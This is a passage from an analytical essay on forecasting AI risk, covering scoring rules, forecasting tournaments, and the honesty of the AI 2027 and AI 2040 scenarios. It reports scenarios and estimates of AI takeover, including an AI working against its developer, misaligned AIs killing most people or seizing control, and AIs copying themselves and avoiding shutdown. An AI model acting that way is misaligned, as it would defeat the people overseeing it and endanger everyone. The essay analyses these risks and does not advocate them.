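| 2% | 0.5% | 0.0196 | 0.000225 | 0.098 | 0.013 |

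The penalty for shading falls by a factor of 100 between the two rows under the Brier score, and by a factor of 11 under the logarithmic score. For the 2% belief, the logarithmic penalty is still 13% of the honest score, while the Brier penalty is about 1%.

The shading is hard to catch under either rule. Ninety-eight times in 100 the unlikely event doesn't happen, and the forecaster who shaded the number down gets the better score. A judge would need about 1,400 independent forecasts of this kind for the expected Brier penalty to reach twice the typical swing from luck, and more than 900 under the logarithmic score. For the 20% belief, a little over 100 forecasts would be enough under the Brier score. Nobody will ever have 1,400 independent forecasts of catastrophe to score, so a forecaster who quietly quarters a small p(doom) runs almost no risk that the scores will show it.

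### What a good score can hide

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains in a town on 40 days out of 100, a forecaster who says "40%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says 70% on 50 of the days, 35 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 50, 5 of which are wet. But only the second forecaster helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects this difference, at 0.24 for the first forecaster and 0.15 for the second.

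The first forecaster is just quoting the base rate, the frequency of such events in general. Recht (2026) goes further in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, arguing that predicting well does not show that the forecaster understands the world, and that there is a mathematical proof of this. He had in mind defensive forecasting, a technique that sets each new probability to cancel out the errors in earlier ones. It can become well calibrated without any theory of what causes the events.

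AI extinction has no base rate, and even a proper scoring rule stops working for it, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who reports a probability of q scores q² if humanity survives and gets no score if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected score is (1 − p)q², which is lowest at q = 0 whatever the value of p. If people ranked all the forecasters in 2036, whoever had said 0% would come first, ahead of Hubinger, who said "above 10%".

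That ranking would mean very little. Someone who puts the risk at 1% gives survival a 99% chance, and someone who puts it at 10% gives survival a 90% chance, so surviving the decade would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1.

### Forecasts of AI progress that have come due

Forecasts of what AI can do are easier to check. The largest test began in 2022 at the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October of that year. Some were experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with proven records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

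By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to the AI progress that then occurred:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
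| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters more so. Even when forecasts are well calibrated, events rated 10% likely happen one time in ten, so a single surprise would prove little. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they were not independent, because the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models could have caused all four, which makes the record closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

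The forecasters were too hopeful about green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters beat neither an algorithm that assumed nothing would change nor one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and it is hard to do better than the base rate on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual.

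People who did well on these short-run questions were about as worried about extinction as people who did badly, and all the correlations were close to zero. Accuracy therefore did not show whose views on long-term risk to trust, as the institute had hoped it would.

In 2025 the institute started a second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it repeatedly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. In nearly all its forecasts, the panel expected far less progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting.

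In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution, with a computer-checked proof, to one of the problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This happened before 2040, so the 60% forecast was not wrong, but it came earlier than the experts expected. Spread evenly over fifteen years, 60% is about 4% a year.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares other LEAP forecasts with results. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, had been more bullish than most members but still underestimated progress. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. He had given a 7% chance that a Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of 2027. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic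 to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

In Todd's overall ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. On the economy, most forecasters expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

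Todd chose which questions to discuss, and selecting striking misses can make a panel look worse than scoring every question would. Panel results are also easy to misread. In one LEAP question, members predicted how others would later judge the pace of AI progress, but the institute's post *Introducing LEAP* at first presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. The institute revised the post after readers objected.

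Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, looked at a survey that forecast results at the end of 2025. It found the median forecast about right on two tests and fairly close on two more. The large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suggested that some of them had not extended the existing trend.

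Even forecasts less than a year ahead can be too conservative when a trend speeds up. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that by December AI would succeed half the time at coding tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best model at the time managed tasks of about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model could manage about 12 hours, although the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With ten months still to go, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

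Most of these forecasts concern tests, and progress on tests may overstate progress in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared AI 2027 with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the scenario implied that AI could handle tasks more than 110 times as long as those it handled inside either company. If Naam is right, the same forecaster could have underestimated progress in test scores while overestimating what those scores would mean in practice.

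### How the AI Futures Project did

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantitative prediction, they calculated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They estimated the overall pace at about 65%, then raised the estimate to about 75% in July, when they had more data. A development that the scenario places a year after publication would take about 18 months at 65% of the predicted pace, or 16 months at 75%.

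The individual results behind the average varied widely. In the story, AI scored 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted. Most predictions without numbers, such as that early AI agents would impress people but prove unreliable, were on schedule.

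The choice of method matters too. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging within categories of prediction, then across the categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%, though they considered those figures worse guides. The length of coding tasks that AI can do grew on schedule compared with their model, but a third too slowly compared with a faulty curve they had originally published. Todd puts overall progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace and counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts.

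Progress has been slower than in the scenario, but Alexander said at the launch that this was about 80% likely, so a pace below 100% is not evidence of bad calibration. Judging calibration would require scoring the probabilities that the forecasters gave to different dates, and most of those dates are still in the future.

Their August 2026 model made the opposite mistake. It gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that they inferred in November from METR's report. Events with a 4% chance sometimes happen, and the speed-up is itself an estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall acceleration was anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and gave the share due to AI only as a rough guess. Lifland and colleagues still treated the result as a failure of the model. They looked for the cause in its inputs and structure but could not reach a firm conclusion.

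A small group that studies AI timelines full time wrote a story that overestimated the pace of AI progress in 2025 and built a model that underestimated it in 2026. The model's error is more serious because the model, unlike the story, was supposed to represent the group's uncertainty.

### Substitutes for waiting

Nobody can score an extinction forecast, so researchers have looked for forecasts that can be scored and might bear on it. One approach is to forecast smaller disasters, as the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) does. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the project in September 2026. Four leading AI models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with their reasons, and the project reports the median. The models do this every week, according to the institute's page *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

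The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the launch figures for a catastrophe in which AI is the immediate cause and at least 10% of the world's population dies:

| Deadline | AI models in AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Harford's figure of under 5% by 2050 is a little lower than the launch figure, perhaps because of the weekly updates. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The forecast for 2030 was about 1.4 times as high under the assumption that AI would improve faster over the next six months than each model had forecast.

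AIRO also asks about smaller harms, counting deaths, illness and economic damage together. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. LEAP has asked about even smaller harms. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough forecast of 15% to 18% by 2031, which people will be able to check.

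A good record on such events would show that a forecaster understands some of the ways AI causes harm, but it would be weaker evidence that they can forecast extinction. The panel most often expected the smaller disasters to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. A forecaster could judge those risks perfectly and still be wrong about whether a superintelligent AI would turn on people.

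Another approach is to look for near-term questions on which worried and unworried people expect different answers. In 2023 Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The participants read, argued and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Most of these questions would have answers by 2030. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31.

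The concerned group's median went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Several concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited growing public attention to AI rather than anything the sceptics had told them. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

One of the best questions the researchers found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

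That sounds feeble, but there is a limit to how much any question can be expected to do. A consistent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after hearing the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. The researchers give an example of a concerned person at 25% who thinks a reassuring result 20% likely. That result would bring the person down to 6.2%, and its absence would push them up to 29.7%:

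0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The person could change their mind a lot, but most likely won't. If both sides expected a question to bring them together, they would already have moved closer.

The two groups mainly disagreed about timing. They gave similar chances of AI doing severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, so answers in 2030 can't settle their disagreement.

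More recently, people have hoped that AI can do the forecasting itself. ForecastBench, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with people on questions about economics, politics and other events. On its scale, as Harford explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and standard language models a little over 61. Someone who gave a 68.9% probability to every event on a list, all of which happened, would score 68.9, which is a Brier score of about 0.097.

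The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* admits a weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, and the AI systems are now answering different ones, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the result for this reason. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it supplies clients with superforecasters' predictions, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters in the comparison worked largely alone, although teams do better. An earlier model's forecasts also had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it saw, and the newest systems may be copying market prices too.

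Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the first problem by giving people and machines the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that luck could easily explain. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. On questions like these, the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people.

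AI forecasters have not been as good at forecasting AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Both weaknesses affect AIRO, because its forecasts of catastrophe depend on how fast AI will improve and some of them are conditional.

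### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics. For extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases to count and no theory from which to calculate a probability. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can show that they are good at judging events like this.

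Gold (2026) adds in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the numbers mislead the public. When people hear "10%" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, they take it for an expert estimate, like a doctor's. Hubinger is an expert on AI, but no field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI.

Survey evidence supports the charge of unreliability, because researchers' answers change with the wording of the question more than they would if the researchers held firm probabilities. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some how many years it would take for AI that outperforms people at every task to have a 50% chance of being feasible, and the answers averaged 17 years. They asked others for the probability by fixed years, and those answers put the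 50% point 34 years away. When they asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), Recht objects on political grounds that charts and simulations make a guess look objective, and so give technical people too much authority over decisions that ought to be democratic. Recht compares AI forecasts with the computer models of the 1970s that predicted collapse from overpopulation, and argues that more research won't help because each new result gives the two sides something new to argue about. Eight weeks of argument had only a small effect in the 2023 study, which is some evidence for that view.

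Recht also doubts that AI 2027 deserves credit for its correct predictions. AI 2027 drew on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, whose companies then spent enormous sums to make those predictions come true. Recht calls such scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". Todd's finding that company heads were more accurate than superforecasters fits this view. But a plan backed by a trillion dollars is good evidence about the future, and forecasters can legitimately use it. Recht's objection weakens the forecasts of catastrophe more, because a company may plan to build an AI researcher by a certain date, but none plans to lose control of it. Correct predictions about revenue and coding therefore do little to support the ending in which AI kills most people.

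Defenders of these estimates can reply that governments have to act on some view of the risk, even an unstated one. A legislature that ignores the danger is treating it as small, and has no better track record to support that view. Unreliable estimates could also be too low. Most forecasters have underestimated what AI would be able to do and how soon, although that does not show that they have underestimated the risk of extinction.

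Another reply is that policy often doesn't need a precise number. One sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. This works whenever both estimates fall on the same side of the risk level at which a measure becomes justified. If tighter security at AI companies is justified at any risk above 0.1%, the sceptics' median of 0.12% is high enough, and so is the concerned group's 20%. If stopping the development of advanced AI for ten years is justified only above 5%, the two groups will disagree about whether to do it, and there is no track record yet that a government could use to decide which group to believe.

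## Is it honest to publish a scenario its authors think unlikely?

AI 2027 has two endings. They split in the autumn of 2027, when the leading American AI company finds evidence that its newest AI is working against it. In the "race" ending, the company presses on to stay ahead of China, and the AI later kills most people. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to AIs that people can monitor. Humanity survives, but a small committee of officials and executives controls the most powerful technology in the world.

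Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in the foreword that they wrote the story one period at a time, without aiming for any particular ending, then scrapped that version and did it again, which produced the race ending. They added the slowdown branch later because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. According to the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the scenario, this was harder because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. The race ending is therefore a guess about what would happen, while the slowdown ending is closer to a demonstration that survival is possible.

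The authors wrote that AI 2027 "is not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote they added that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of making the prediction come true. "We emphatically are not doing this," they wrote, and said they hoped the events in the story would never happen.

The authors steered only one of the two branches towards a chosen result, so the branches are not an even comparison. Readers could easily find a moral anyway, because two stories that are identical up to one decision look like an experiment. The lesson seems to be that people survive if they slow down and die if they race.

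The group later estimated the risks of similar choices in AI 2040, where it refers readers to AI 2027's race ending for a full-speed race, called Plan D, and to the slowdown ending for a plan in which the leading company gives up part of its lead. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a detailed guide from a Japanese consultancy, reports that Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% for the race and 40% for the slowdown, which makes takeover the likelier result either way. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, another author of both scenarios, put the chance of takeover under the slowdown plan at about 70%. The group calls that plan "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". So the authors were not recommending the slowdown in AI 2027's happier ending, and most of them would not expect it to turn out that well.

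Both endings also come after the part of the story that the authors trusted most. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page says the group starts its role-playing exercises in April 2027 of the scenario because that is the last point "anywhere close to a robust prediction", after which governments might do almost anything.

### A recommendation that contains predictions

Some critics complained that *AI 2027* described two futures without offering a practical way to reach a good one. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a prescriptive scenario subtitled "Plan A". In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They declare their AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause new training while they set up monitoring. Companies then publish almost all their research, which lets dozens of competitors catch up. In 2035, when AI matches the best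 human experts in every field, governments stop it from becoming more capable so that researchers can work out how to make superintelligence safe. In 2040, people start handing control to AIs, and superintelligence follows. Without the deal, it would have arrived in about 2030.

The authors describe Plan A on its front page as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and say it isn't their best guess about the future. They recommend that governments adopt the plan and predict what would happen if governments did. In its launch announcement, the AI Futures Project also called the plan "plausible enough to aim for".

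Much of AI 2040 is therefore a conditional forecast, and critics can fairly judge it as one. In the story the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, suspected that any scenario with such growth is "really science fantasy". Because growth is one of the effects the authors predict, they can't answer him by saying that Plan A is only a recommendation. They could say that the plan would still make sense with slower growth, or that they already admit to being unsure of the economic figures.

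Kokotajlo discussed the plan's mixed status in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded that July. The general rule, he said, is that everything in the story is a prediction except the key recommendations. Some parts don't fit the rule:

| Part of the story | Status |
|---|---|
| The US and China make a deal, and companies publish their research | Recommended, but not expected |
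| AI progress up to 2029 | One plausible pace, though Kokotajlo expects it to be a bit faster |
| Only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37 | Predicted if governments adopt the plan |
| The US pays foreigners a much smaller dividend than it pays Americans | Predicted, but not what the authors want |
| Superintelligence arrives soon after the handover in 2040 | Chosen to keep the story moving |

The dividend distributes revenue from taxes on AI and robots. By 2035 it pays each American adult about $1 million a year and people abroad an average of $9,000. Kokotajlo would like the payments to be equal in the long run, but wrote what seemed politically realistic. The last row comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, in which Scott Alexander, who rewrote some sections of the scenario, explains that the AIs begin their intelligence explosion so soon "just for narrative flow". Alexander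 thinks people should give the AIs until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it is safe.

One of the recommendations has also changed. In the story, the international deal comes before any serious regulation at home. By late July, Kokotajlo wished the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. He now considered that order more plausible and a better strategy.

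### How likely the authors think it is

A supplement to AI 2040 compares Plan A with the alternatives, and Hamamoto gives these figures from it. The chance of a great future is Lifland's estimate, assuming that people attempt the plan from early 2029. The last column shows the range of answers from five of the authors.

| Plan | Chance of a great future if tried | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|
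| A: verified slowdown with China | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects and spend the extra time on safety | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company gives up part of its lead | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 10% | 25–50% |

The group also describes Plan S, an indefinite halt, but gives it no separate odds. All five authors think the race is the most likely path.

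80,000 Hours gives a higher range, 5–20%, in its summary of the Kokotajlo interview. That range is for "Plan A (or something like it)", which should be more likely than Plan A alone. The group also updated some of its supplements between July and late September, so the estimates may have changed. The 3–15% range comes from the group's own comparison, which Hamamoto reread in late October, and is the better one to quote for Plan A itself.

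Multiplying it by Lifland's 42% gives a roughly 1% to 6% chance that governments try Plan A and a great future follows. The exact story, including its dates and dividends, is far less likely.

A person can honestly recommend something they think is unlikely to happen. A doctor can sincerely advise a patient to stop smoking while expecting the patient to carry on, as long as the doctor believes stopping would help. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of AI 2040, wrote at its launch that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it seemed worthwhile. For the recommendation of Plan A to be honest, he and his co-authors must believe their conditional forecast, that the world would do much better under Plan A than without it.

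There is little evidence for that forecast beyond the authors' reasoning. The group has run about 100 role-playing exercises, of which about ten began with the United States and China already agreeing in principle to something like Plan A. Kokotajlo said that those games went much better on average, but some still ended badly. In roughly two of them, a new American government lifted the restrictions and misaligned AIs took over. Ten games are a small sample, and the person playing the AIs usually decides whether they are misaligned, so the results partly reflect what the players already believed. The forecast will probably never get a better test, because if the odds are right, there is at least an 85% chance that nobody will ever try the plan.

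### Which parts do the authors want?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had critiqued drafts for the group, called AI 2040 an "optimistic forecast" and objected that readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included to be realistic. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz calls the description correct and says many readers had the same problem.

Ngo's main example is the handover in 2040. The authors might think it is the best outcome, the best feasible one, or the one most likely to win readers over. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and they hand control to the AIs in 2040. Ngo thinks this is much too fast for ordinary people to understand and consent to. Mowshowitz would also prefer a slower handover, and writes that the authors would too. So the most memorable event in the recommended future happens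 faster than its authors would like, and readers have to find this out elsewhere.

Ngo also worries about the effect on later debate. When authors leave out a slower or more democratic path because they think it is politically impossible, other people may take its absence as a sign that even safety advocates don't want it. That would make the better option harder to achieve.

Kokotajlo largely accepted the criticism. He told 80,000 Hours that he felt "a bit bad about this" and that the group had noticed the problem before the launch and could have done more to fix it by delaying. The group had written a supplement that tries to separate recommendations from predictions. This helps readers who want to check a particular detail, but most people will never open it.

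### The defences

The authors' main argument for writing a story is what they call scenario scrutiny. They think most AI policy proposals turn out to be less likely to work than they seemed, or to have worse side effects, when someone tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which they succeed. For example, a policy paper can recommend "international verification" without further detail, but someone writing a story about it has to explain who inspects the data centres, how they find hidden chips, and what happens if someone cheats.

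This is a good reason to write the story, and the authors also describe how Plan A could fail, for example when regulators wrongly approve a dangerous AI. But it is a weaker reason to think readers will judge the plan better. Detail makes a story easier to believe, so readers may miss problems that the writers found while writing it. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, similarly objected that the scenario format makes a future look more coherent than it is.

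Alexander explains that America makes only good choices in the story, by "narrative fiat", while other countries behave believably and try to thwart it when they have reason to. The scrutiny can therefore cover whether China would accept a deal and whether the inspections would catch cheating, but it skips the crucial step of whether an American government would offer the deal and keep its side of it for a decade.

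Alexander's own defence has two parts, and neither requires Plan A to be likely today. The first is that Plan A is a wish list and a "floor". When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a job retraining programme, voters should ask where that would lead and whether the result would be as good as Plan A. The second is the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises, when people turn to whatever plausible plan is ready.

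The floor is a fair standard for comparing where plans lead, but people choosing which plan to support also need to know the odds. By Lifland's estimates, replacing the race with Plan A would raise the chance of a great future by 32 percentage points, and replacing it with domestic regulation would raise it by 15. Suppose one campaign could make Plan A one percentage point more likely, and another could make domestic regulation three points more likely, each at the expense of the race. The first would add 0.32 points to the chance of a great future and the second would add 0.45, so the second would do more good even though Plan A leads to a better outcome.

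Mowshowitz doesn't endorse Plan A as written, but he defends the format more broadly. He argues that any detailed scenario includes unlikely events, because real history is full of them and a story has to follow one path. Ngo had advised the group to remove the dates for events after the deal. Mowshowitz answers that critics would then have mocked the authors for leaving them out, and that people who read only the headline wouldn't have engaged with the content anyway.

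The point about unlikely events conflates scenarios that are improbable because they are detailed with scenarios whose central event is improbable. The race ending of AI 2027 is improbable mainly because of its detail. Without that detail, the scenario is "companies race and lose control of AI", which has a probability of about 19% to 38% by the group's figures. AI 2040 is still improbable when reduced to "governments adopt Plan A", at only 3% to 15%. Readers who know that detailed stories rarely come true in full will correctly discount the dates and dividends in AI 2040, but they could still believe that its authors expect a deal with China.

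The headline argument is also incomplete. Voters and legislators who read only headlines still affect what governments do, so it matters if the headlines mislead them.

### Hopeful essays by company heads

The people who run AI companies also publish attractive scenarios, usually with less explanation of how likely they are. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic described what powerful AI could do "if everything goes right". He predicted that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, and also discussed mental health, poverty, government and the meaning of work. He gave no probability that everything would go right, but he wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace as he expected it to favour health.

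In January 2026, Amodei published a companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, about the dangers of AI systems escaping control, terrorists and dictators using AI, and mass unemployment. Amodei came closer to an overall forecast there, writing without giving a number that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. Amodei's 25% estimate of disaster is consistent with good odds, but someone who read only the hopeful essay would be unlikely to guess it.

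Amodei was still honest about the first essay's status, because he stated the condition at the start. The essay also shows that a hopeful scenario need not exaggerate the technology. In its footnotes, AI 2027, which predicted faster change than the essay did, calls the essay commendable but objects to Amodei's advice that people who expect even faster change should "touch grass".

Sam Altman of OpenAI made less effort to separate hope from expectation in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that "the takeoff has started", that 2026 would probably bring systems able to work out new insights, and that intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant in the 2030s. He qualified some of the near-term claims with "likely" and "may", but he stated the abundance in the plain future tense, which on Cariani's account makes it an assertion as well as a prediction. He also wrote that people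 must solve the safety problems and then share access to superintelligence widely, but he gave no probability that they would. The essay ends with a wish for an uneventful passage through superintelligence, so a reader can't tell whether "gentle" in the title is a forecast or part of that wish.

### The same confusion with bad futures

Unlikely scenarios can also mislead when they are frightening. During the 2010s, climate scientists generally used four standard pathways for future greenhouse gases, the highest of which was RCP8.5. The 8.5 is the extra heating by 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Its modellers meant it as a high-end case, and roughly nine in ten of the published scenarios without climate policy had lower emissions.

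Many researchers and journalists nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which suggests what to expect if governments do nothing new. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters urged them to stop. RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century and led to about 5°C of warming, while Hausfather and Peters thought existing policies pointed to about 3°C. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that year that RCP8.5 still closely matched total emissions since 2005 and remained useful for planning up to 2050. Their argument supports using it for some purposes, but doesn't make it the most likely future for 2100.

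This could happen without anyone lying. The developers had attached no probabilities to the four pathways, so users supplied their own. RCP8.5 also assumed no climate policy, and users could easily mistake one possible future without climate policy for the expected one.

The UK had a similar argument over Covid. In December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread, modellers advising the government published scenarios for England in which deaths peaked at 600 to 6,000 a day if ministers added no further restrictions. The modellers said these were not predictions, but much of the press reported them as if they were. Ministers added no major restrictions in England, and deaths peaked at fewer than 300 a day.

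Fraser Nelson, then editor of *The Spectator*, asked Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling group, why a set of the scenarios had left out the possibility that Omicron was milder than the previous variant. "We generally model what we are asked to model," Medley replied, explaining that officials had little use for a scenario that gave them nothing to decide. That approach is sensible when the readers are officials who know how the scenarios were chosen, but members of the public didn't know, and could reasonably assume that the lowest number in the scenarios was the best outcome anyone thought possible.

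Calling the figures "scenarios" doesn't completely excuse them either. "If ministers add no restrictions, deaths will peak in this range" is a conditional forecast, and the condition was roughly met. Although people became more cautious by themselves and many got booster vaccines, the outcome still counts against the range.

### When an unlikely scenario does not mislead

Readers of a scenario usually want to know how likely the outcome is, and the story alone can't tell them. Suppose that a forecaster thinks Plan A has a 10% chance of happening, and that a great future is 42% likely with it and 15% likely without it. The overall chance of a great future is then

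0.1 × 42% + 0.9 × 15% ≈ 18%

A reader who forgets that the plan probably won't happen will take the forecaster's estimate to be 42%, more than twice what it actually is. To avoid that mistake, the reader has to know roughly how likely the forecaster thinks the plan is and what the forecaster expects if it doesn't happen.

Even a careful reader can make this error. Hamamoto had studied AI 2040 closely enough to explain the plan to company executives, but the first version of his guide to it presented 42% as the team's estimated chance of success. He corrected the figure in a later revision.

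Readers also need to know which events the authors chose and which they expect to follow from those choices. Otherwise they will mistake a concession for a goal, as with the unequal dividend, or assume that slowing down would normally lead to humanity's survival, as it does in AI 2027's slowdown ending. They also need to know how the authors picked the scenario from the alternatives. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, from a new AI winter (a long stall in progress) to an intelligence explosion, and says the researchers chose them partly to be diverse and thought-provoking. Nobody could expect both a stall and an explosion, so a reader is less likely to mistake either for a forecast. Presenting several scenarios isn't enough on its own, though, since people mistook RCP8.5 for a forecast even though it was one of four.

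An unlikely scenario is honest if its authors believe its conditional claims and tell readers this where they will see it. AI 2040 meets much of this standard. Its authors say on the front page that they don't expect the plan to happen, describe four worse or riskier alternatives at length, and publish their odds, though only in a supplement. They do least well at separating what they want from what they settled for. The year in the title is the clearest example, since they expect superintelligence much sooner than 2040 and would prefer a slower handover than the one they describe.

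## May a forecaster soften a frightening forecast?

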